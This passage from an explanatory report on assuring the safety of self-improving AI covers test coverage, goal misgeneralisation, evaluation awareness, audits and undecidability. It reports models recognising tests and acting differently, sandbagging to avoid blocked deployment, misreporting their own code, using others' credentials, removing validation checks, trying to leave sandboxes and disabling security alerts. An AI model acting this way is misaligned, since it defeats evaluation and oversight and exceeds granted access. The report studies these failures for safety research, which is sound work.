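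The bound limits what a developer can claim, but the system may still behave perfectly in the untested 1%. To claim more, the developer has to reduce w, the share of uses in untested conditions, or find reasons to believe that b, the failure rate in those conditions, is low. With w at 1%, a target of one failure in 10 billion uses requires b to be at most one in 100 million, even if the system never fails in tested conditions.

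For a fixed product, a developer can reduce w, the share of uses that fall outside the tests, and can estimate it by checking a random sample of real uses. If none of 30,000 sampled uses falls outside the tests, w is below about one in 10,000 by the rule of three. But that estimate applies only to today's users and today's system. A more capable successor will have new uses that may raise w, and nobody can sample those uses in advance. Attackers also deliberately look for untested conditions, so w may be close to 1 for their requests.

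### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can behave well in a great many cases without having learned the intended rule, so its good behaviour doesn't guarantee that b is low. One way this can happen is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers meant to teach.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get there competently. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

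Di Langosco and colleagues distinguished goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence. If the agent died or got stuck, they counted it as a capability failure. They counted goal misgeneralisation only when the agent missed the coin but still completed the run. The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent system often fails visibly and stops, whereas a competent one can make a lot of progress towards the wrong goal.

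An agent that only runs to the right will still bump into many coins, so its raw success rate can overstate how well it seeks them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels. In the test levels, it got the coin 59.13% of the time, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. If 1% of future levels resembled those test levels, it would miss the coin about 4,000 times in a million levels. That is less than half of what the untested-share bound allows, but tests on the original levels would show none of these failures.

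The percentages from CoinRun, a small game, do not carry over to current models, but the ambiguity in its training does. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so no number of further tests on such levels could reveal which goal the agent had learned. Safety training may leave a similar ambiguity. A model trained on many refusals of harmful requests may have learned to avoid harm, or only to refuse requests that resemble the examples.

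### What happens to safeguards when the system changes

Pu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2026 in which large models' safeguards weakened without hostile input, after harmless further training or through experience that a system had accumulated. A developer who improves a model at an unrelated task may therefore also change how it responds to dangerous requests. The developer will miss any loss of safety if they test only the new skill.

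Pu and colleagues also report evidence that the scores used to decide whether to accept an update can rise while correctness on an outside measure falls. A developer who watched only the acceptance scores would think the system was improving as it got worse. These results show that both failures can happen, so b cannot be assumed to be low, but they do not give a rate that can be used in the formula for a different system.

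The unexpected failures of OpenAI's long-running model happened in conditions closer to ordinary use. In the formula, w was above zero even in limited internal use, and b was high enough for staff to notice.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use earlier evidence without claiming to know more than they do. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors can justify. Here the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the design meets its target", and then calculates the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with that belief would give.

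Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated this for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality under the classical method, which is the rule of three again. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs fewer miles. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of probability is on a fatality rate just above the permitted one. The odds that the car is safe enough then start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, an increase of about 2.1 times, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs the odds to increase 171 times, which takes 476 million.

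The method depends on how well the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also show that if the assessor's only prior belief is that the car meets a given target, no amount of incident-free driving will support a claim stricter than that target.

When the version changes, the amount of testing needed also depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues assume that the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong belief about the design applied only to the old version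 and the assessor has only a weaker comparison to offer for the new one.

Beyond a certain point, the longer the old version ran without a fatality, the more testing the new version needs. This is because, in the worst case, a longer clean record gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

These doubts accumulate as a system improves itself. If an assessor is 99% confident that each version is no worse than the last, and the doubts are independent, confidence that no step made the system worse falls to about 80% after 22 generations. Based on the car figures, comparing the latest version with the first would then require the 170 million extra miles.

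The more recent *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to changed surroundings. In its example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. The researchers therefore put 90% confidence in the claim that summer is no worse. 1,000 clean winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim only from 84.4% to 89.9%.

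Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car itself to future work. The formulas of Zhao and colleagues already allow for a new version, so the main obstacle is evidence rather than mathematics. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer roads are no harder than winter roads, but nobody has comparable records for an AI successor that may have acquired new abilities. If the only reason to call the successor "no worse" is that it passed its parent's tests, the argument assumes without evidence that it is also no worse outside those tests. The method remains valid for self-modifying AI, but the belief it depends on may no longer be justified.

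Developers can reduce their dependence on that belief by releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy by Bishop and colleagues that limits a car's exposure at first and relaxes the limit as the car builds up a record of safe operation. Such a policy needs predictions of future safety, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure. Staging limits the damage while evidence is scarce, but it helps only if the system stays in each stage long enough and early failures are small enough to survive.

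### Varying the tests on purpose

Developers can also choose tests that cover the known ways conditions vary, rather than relying on random samples. Results from CoinRun are somewhat encouraging. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), other researchers repeated the experiment with the coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each training level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one. A fairly small amount of variation in training was enough to separate the two goals, and the intended goal generalised well beyond the training range.

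That result depended on someone knowing that the coin's position mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a method that leaves more of the search for revealing situations to the training procedure. Regret is the difference between the best score possible in a situation and the score the agent achieves. Selecting high-regret situations for training tends to turn up levels where pursuing the wrong goal greatly lowers the score, such as those with the coin far from the end. The researchers found that this reduced goal misgeneralisation. Selecting the situations with the lowest scores is less reliable, because some levels offer every agent a low score. Even the regret-based method can choose only from situations that the designers' level generator can produce.

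Deliberately varying the test conditions assumes that developers know which dimensions matter, and that behaviour between the tested points resembles behaviour at those points. The second assumption is often sound for bridges, since a beam that can carry ten tonnes can also carry nine. Littlewood and Strigini warned that it doesn't hold for software, which fails under particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, as 20 dimensions with five settings each give about 95 trillion combinations.

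Self-modification undermines test results least when the dimensions to be tested stay the same. Developers can run the same suite on every successor, and for a small change to a familiar system this may catch most regressions. The approach fails when a new ability adds a dimension that the suite does not cover. For instance, developers testing a model that cannot use a network have no reason to vary the network's defences.

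### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back

Developers can try to keep the system from acting in unfamiliar conditions instead of predicting what it will do in them. A detector checks for unfamiliar inputs and triggers a fallback, such as stopping the car, when it finds one. If the detector catches a share d of the untested conditions and the fallback always works, the floor under the failure rate drops from w to w × (1 − d). With w at 1% and a detector that catches 99% of cases, the floor becomes one in 10,000. To reach one in 10 billion, the detector could miss only one unfamiliar case in 100 million.

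Showing that a safety control misses very few dangerous actions also requires testing. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a rule that lets robots refuse actions. A program scores each proposed action for danger, and the robot acts only if the score is below a threshold. The designers set the threshold using a calibration set of earlier decisions with known outcomes, so that the share of actions that both pass and prove unsafe stays below a chosen limit. That limit cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases the lowest possible limit is 0.1%, and a limit of one in 10 billion would take about 10 billion cases.

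The guarantee also requires new decisions to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. The unfamiliar inputs that the detector is meant to catch break this condition. Self-modification also breaks it, because the calibration cases came from the parent system and a successor may propose different actions. Recalibrating the detector for each generation restores the guarantee, but only for the conditions developers sampled.

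The fallback is easier to assure because it can be much simpler than the system it protects. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the learned part of a car with a safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, can avoid accidents by itself and can be rigorously verified. Britain's nuclear industry followed a related principle. Its guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand, so plants also needed separate mechanisms. The fallback should differ from the main system, because even independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

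A fallback also assumes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it in time. This can be easier in AI development than in driving, because a developer can halt a training run or keep the previous generation in service, while a car on a motorway cannot safely stop where it is. Those options disappear once a model has copied itself elsewhere or people depend on it to run something they cannot switch off. Self-modification can also defeat the fallback, so the system must not have permission to rewrite the detector or the stopping mechanism. Even then, a successor may do something dangerous through steps that resemble its parent's, which a detector fitted to the parent would not flag.

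## When the system can recognise a test

Statistical conclusions from testing depend on a system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An unreliable system meets this condition because a programming error makes it fail on particular inputs, and testers who try those inputs see the failure. An adversarial system's failures may depend on whether someone is observing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept giving clean results. People wrote that software deliberately, but a trained model could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

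Whether the system is being observed is one of the conditions in the formula for the untested share, w. If a system can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, nearly all real use falls outside the tested conditions. Then w is close to 1, and a clean test record puts almost no limit on the failure rate in use.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsafe after it passes is:

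(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2%

Now suppose the unsafe model recognises 80% of tests and always passes those. It passes the rest at the old rate, so its overall pass rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84%. The chance that it is unsafe after a pass becomes:

(0.10 × 0.84) / (0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 8.6%

Passing the test only slightly lowers the developer's 10% estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe, because safe and unsafe models now get similar results. If an unsafe model recognised 95% of tests, the estimate would fall to 9.7%.

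Repeating the test helps only if the model doesn't recognise the whole series. If the model starts with a 10% chance of being unsafe and recognises none of the tests, five independent passes would reduce that chance to about one in 27,000. If an unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising all five tests and otherwise recognises none, five passes would reduce the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 8.5%. Even with this much recognition, one failed test would raise the chance from 10% to 64%.

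The example assumes that the unsafe model recognises tests, that this changes its behaviour, and that the change hides the danger. The evidence for these assumptions varies in strength.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. Researchers can measure it by showing models transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes how Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often, and some treated the question itself as a sign of a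 test.

A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is in a test may never raise the question unprompted. Other researchers therefore count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in September 2025 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. During an experimental stretch of its training, the rate in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this stretch of reinforcement learning came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere. Training for capability alone was enough to produce the rise, and a self-improving system would presumably give each successor more training of that kind.

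Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behaviour they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how a task is graded or overseen. Metagaming became more common in both alignment and capability tests, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The finding comes from Neo Research and covers models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

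OpenAI reported in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that its models detect tests better with each generation and can adjust their answers to what they infer the evaluator expects. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists clues the models detect, including inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response.

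Counting a model's written remarks can underestimate how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without saying it. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models also sometimes write that they are being tested during real use, but this is rare in ordinary traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

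### Behaving differently because of it

The September 2025 study tested for a causal effect by altering the models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming, when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added such remarks. OpenAI and Apollo had used special training to cut covert actions to under 1%, but according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, part of that improvement may have come from better recognition of tests and might not carry over to real use. However, Apollo Research found that models only sometimes acted on the knowledge that they were being tested, and in some cases took the misaligned action even after correctly guessing what the test was for.

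Recognition can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings when acting as agents in a safety test and in similar real situations from anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The share of cases in which a model wrote that it was being evaluated ranged from 57.0% to 83.7% in the test, but only from 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

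The important difference was what the models thought the test measured. When they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its success substantially and telling it a wrong one lowered it. The test cases and real cases match only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

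A later model may respond more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement had no effect. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and peralice called all of it very tentative.

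Anthropic produced the opposite effect on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on benchmarks but was no worse than the normal model on alignment tasks that involved no hacking or grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports one exception, in which the model helped with things it otherwise refused if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A developer who tested this model only under obvious grading would overestimate how dangerous it is in ordinary conversation.

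Recognising a test therefore changes some models' behaviour in either direction, depending on what the model infers the test rewards. The 99% pass rate assumed for safe models in the Bayesian example may be too high. Suppose safe models often misread the test and pass only 60% of the time, while unsafe ones still pass 84% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 13.5%. Developers need to know how the test affects safe models before they can interpret a pass.

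### Doing so in order to deceive

A model that behaves well during a test may be hiding something, or may be doing what the test seems to call for. Most of the evidence fits either explanation. Metagaming also occurs in coding tasks that only ask a model to fix bugs, where it has no misconduct to hide. A participant in the discussion *Following up on our previous work on verbalized eval awareness* said that the findings leave open whether such reasoning serves a further goal.

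The result closest to deception concerns deliberate underperformance. Researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a set threshold would block its deployment. The final version deliberately scored low in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of its capability training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment at least partly motivated this. During capability training, reasoning about the evaluation also increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. This is strategic behaviour towards evaluators, but the researchers had announced both the test and the consequence, so the model did not have to recognise either for itself.

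peralice found a different kind of dishonesty in Fable 5.2. The model seemed almost never to cheat in most of the environments of an unfinished benchmark, and peralice at first assumed that the automatic graders had raised false alarms about the rest. On closer inspection, the model had made false claims about the numbers in its own code. It misled the reader about its work, but this does not show that it behaved well elsewhere in order to pass as safe.

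None of this work shows an ordinary model consistently recognising tests and passing them to conceal a plan. Apollo Research said it did not think the 2025 models were capable of the most concerning forms of scheming. The unsafe model in the Bayesian example is therefore worse than any observed so far. It is still reasonable to plan for such a model, because models have become better at recognising tests as they have become more capable, and because a model of that kind would fail few tests, making it hard to detect.

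### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer, and its value depends on whether that text reflects how the model reached its decision. An OpenAI-led study tested whether models can change their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words while solving a problem. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the 13 models in the study managed this in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. This is encouraging for anyone who monitors the reasoning. But the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which other models had overtaken by late 2026, and a model that fails to follow an instruction about wording might still be able to conceal a motive.

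The text can also become harder to interpret even when the model isn't trying to conceal anything. During o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to whoever might be checking the model's work, and researchers noticed this only after extensive reading by hand. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples after the capability training to 2.7% in the released version, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write its metagaming down. Training a model directly against such remarks would not answer this question, since it might only make its recognition of tests harder to detect.

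In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less reliable for monitoring. A developer who relied on a predecessor's written reasoning therefore has to measure again how reliable such reasoning is in the successor. If the successor mentions tests less often, it may recognise fewer of them or may only write about them less.

### More realistic tests and records of real use

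If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, developers can make the tests look more real. Anthropic starts some scenarios from transcripts of real internal work and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI uses anonymised real conversations to simulate how different models would behave in them. Even then, developers have to simulate some of the surroundings, such as replies from tools. If one simulated reply contradicts an earlier one, the model can notice that the scenario is artificial, even though the user's request may be genuine.

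The best evidence that such tests can help comes from OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI found that improving the model on tests built from its earlier failures led to safer behaviour once it was back in use. But a record of real use contains only what people asked of earlier models.

This method needs fresh validation after every substantial modification, because the next generation of the system may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the last. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test and production behaviour, which is a direct check. But production data exist only once people are using the new model, so this check can be made only after the decision to deploy it.

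Monitoring a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial surroundings, though the model may still notice the monitoring. It has also found failures that don't involve the model recognising a test. A user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. Like staged release, monitoring helps only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

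### Reading and altering internal representations

A neural network represents a concept as a pattern of numerical activity. Researchers can also sometimes find the pattern linked to "this is a test" and weaken it while the model runs. If the model then behaves worse, its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves.

When Anthropic weakened one such pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's remarks about being tested fell from about 80% of cases to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures come second-hand from Longterm Wiki, a reference site, and deserve some caution. If a similar intervention reduced recognition from 80% to 40% in the Bayesian example, a pass would lower the chance that the model is unsafe to about 5.5% instead of 8.6%. That is an improvement, but still well above the 2.2% for a model that recognises no tests.

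Any interference with a network may also damage it, and that damage alone may make the model misbehave. Anthropic therefore compared the results with the effect of random patterns. In a forum thread started by Igor Ivanov, one participant expected that careful comparisons of this kind could separate the effects of lost awareness and lost intelligence. Another replied that companies might not make the comparison routinely, and that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment evaluations with the intervention in place.

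This method can work even when the model recognises a test without saying so, which a count of written remarks would miss. But it depends on finding the right pattern, and further training can change how a network represents a concept. Researchers would therefore have to find the pattern again in each successor, confirm that weakening it still has the intended effect, and check that the successor has no other representation of the same idea. They could automate much of this work.

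### Audits with full access

Auditors search for failures rather than waiting for them to appear in a fixed set of tests. OpenAI gives AI auditing agents a large amount of computing power to look for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such findings are useful because, as in the Bayesian example, a failure remains strong evidence even if a pass has lost most of its value. However, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* points out that these searches don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

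Adversarial search can also uncover behaviour that training has suppressed. In the September 2025 study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later alignment training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In July 2026 Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, noted that auditors in a recent game had failed to identify the flawed model. It argued that people should not expect an audit to catch misaligned models if they often know about the audit and can strategically conceal their misalignment. Redwood proposes measuring the abilities a model would need to mislead an audit, including its ability to notice one. If those abilities are weak, a clean audit is stronger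 evidence. But this is another argument from inability, and it stops holding when a successor gains the missing abilities.

Outside auditors may find what a company's own staff overlook. OpenAI admitted four organisations in November: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site work, discussions with employees and publication. Such access allows auditors to combine tests with internal records.

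Once auditors find a flaw, developers can test every successor for it, but a clean audit of one version may not hold for the next. In the September 2025 study, a model's deceptive actions increased again when researchers trained it further for performance alone after the safety training. An audit between the two rounds of training would have missed this increase.

Anthropic plans to maintain parallel lines of argument rather than rely on realistic tests alone. Like the three barriers around a training run, these lines could all weaken at once. One possible shared cause is better situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Anthropic warns that models may understand both the tests and the monitoring around them better than researchers believe. A successor with that understanding could weaken the evidence from realistic tests, written reasoning and monitoring at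 the same time. Methods that work on the model's internals are less exposed to this, but they take the most work to re-establish after the model changes.

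## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A proof can cover conditions that nobody has tested, because it is based on how the program works rather than on a sample of its behaviour. A program's ability to recognise when it is being tested doesn't weaken the proof either, since checking the proof doesn't require running the program.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give a small example. A network looks at a picture and outputs a number that should be the probability that the picture shows a cat. All the labels in its training data are 0 or 1, but nothing stops the network from producing 1.7 or −3 for an unfamiliar picture. A developer can pass the output x through one more step:

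clip(x) = min(1, max(0, x))

The larger of 0 and x is at least 0 for any x, so the smaller of 1 and that number lies between 0 and 1. The final output therefore lies between 0 and 1 for every picture, including pictures nobody has taken yet. The proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it still holds after the network is retrained.

The guarantee is weak, since the network can still classify every dog as a cat. The proof also covers only ordinary numbers, while computers have a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Some versions of the clip function return that value unchanged. The developer has to add a line of code to catch it, and will do so only after noticing that the proof doesn't cover it.

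*Provably Safe AI*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a proof about an algorithm that a machine had learned. Researchers used an automated method to extract the algorithm from a black box that could add numbers and write it as Python code. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The speaker called this a toy example. The proof concerns the extracted code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run that code instead of the black box, or show that the two always agree.

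### Rice's theorem

The main theoretical reason to doubt that proof can go much further is a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

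The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the algorithm would be wrong about that program.

Now suppose that an algorithm D decides some non-trivial property P. A program that runs forever on every input either has P or lacks it. Take the case where it lacks P, and choose any program Q that has P. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w:

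1. Write a new program N that, on any input y, first runs M on w and then, if that run ends, runs Q on y.
2. If M halts on w, N gives the same outputs as Q and so has P. If M never halts on w, N runs forever on every input and so lacks P.
3. Ask D whether N has P. The answer reveals whether M halts on w.

D would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so D cannot exist. If the program that runs forever has P, as it does when P is "never outputs a harmful command", then Q must be a program that lacks P, and the rest of the argument is the same.

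Melo and colleagues apply a similar argument to a verifier of AI alignment. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves. A verifier that must always give the right answer fails on this model, because either answer would be wrong. A verifier that may answer "not proved" can reject the model. The model then behaves well, so the verifier has rejected a safe program, but it has not approved an unsafe one. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides every program. It does not rule out proving a property of a particular program, as with the clip function.

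### Undecidability and superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to the control of a superintelligence. The proof supposes a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm people when run on data D. It then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and, if that run ends, carries out a routine that harms people. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I. The perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and has some harmful operation available, and concludes that containment is incomputable.

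The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on its definition of containment. The containment strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, so it can neither miss a predictable harm nor block a harmless action. Real controls can block some harmless actions. For instance, a developer could stop every run after a million steps and test in isolation whether the harmful routine comes up within that limit, or could remove the routine. A program that can simulate any Turing machine is still general in the mathematical sense even if it has no way to send a message off its computer.

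Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. That may be true, but the theorem does not establish what a useful machine requires. They also argue that a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, but people can also write simple programs in such languages and prove properties of them.

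Busy beavers show that particular cases can be proved even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all machines of its size that eventually halt, writes the most symbols. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016, the five-state case was still unsolved because nobody had proved that about 40 remaining machines run forever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case gives less reason for optimism, since the record holder in 2016 took more than 10^36,534 steps to halt. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs of particular cases, but those proofs may still be too hard to find.

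Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for a broader impossibility. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
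- Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with the order "Disobey!". Whether a machine obeys or disobeys it, the machine fails to follow an order, so no machine can obey every order that someone can phrase. Developers can avoid the paradox by specifying which orders the machine must follow, and a shutdown command isn't self-contradictory. He objects to delegated control because the machine would be in charge instead of people, which follows from the definition. He treats the other two kinds of control as compromises that give up some safety or some control, but he doesn't prove how much they must give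 up.

Yampolskiy also argues that controlling AI would require solving other problems already known to be unsolvable. This follows only if control requires solving those problems in their general form. He accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that a system with limited autonomy could be very useful at limited risk. He rules out complete safety with complete control, at 100% certainty, and considers any lower standard inadequate where human extinction is possible. A developer working to a risk budget has already given up 100% certainty, so the dispute is about how large that budget should be.

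*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023), a popular version of the argument, says that to control a superintelligence, people must be able to explain and predict its choices, and to verify those explanations and predictions. Hunt and Yampolskiy doubt that anyone can predict the choices of a much more intelligent system. But some guarantees don't require such predictions. A beginner playing chess online cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if the software accepts only legal moves.

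### An absolute verifier, and systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends these results in two directions. For a fixed system, he argues that no verifier can be sound (accept only systems that meet the specification), complete (accept all such systems) and tractable (finish in a reasonable time) at once. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for programs with unlimited inputs.

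Real computers are finite, and Melo and colleagues point out that if a network always halts and its input has L bits, someone can in principle check all 2^L inputs. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works for any single finite system. He objects that a self-modifying system may move to a different finite configuration, and that Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies no algorithm can decide for every safety rule whether it holds in all finite configurations. A developer might not need such an algorithm if they can check each configuration before it runs. The practical obstacle is time, since checking every 64-bit input at a billion checks a second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover every input without checking each one, as the two-step argument about the clip function did.

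Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves its safety status. He concludes that even if developers know the current program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

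That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, "safe" means the program gives an answer for every input. The modification keeps the answer for input 0 and deletes all the others, so every successor is unsafe. Anyone who knows the current program is safe also knows its successor won't be. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

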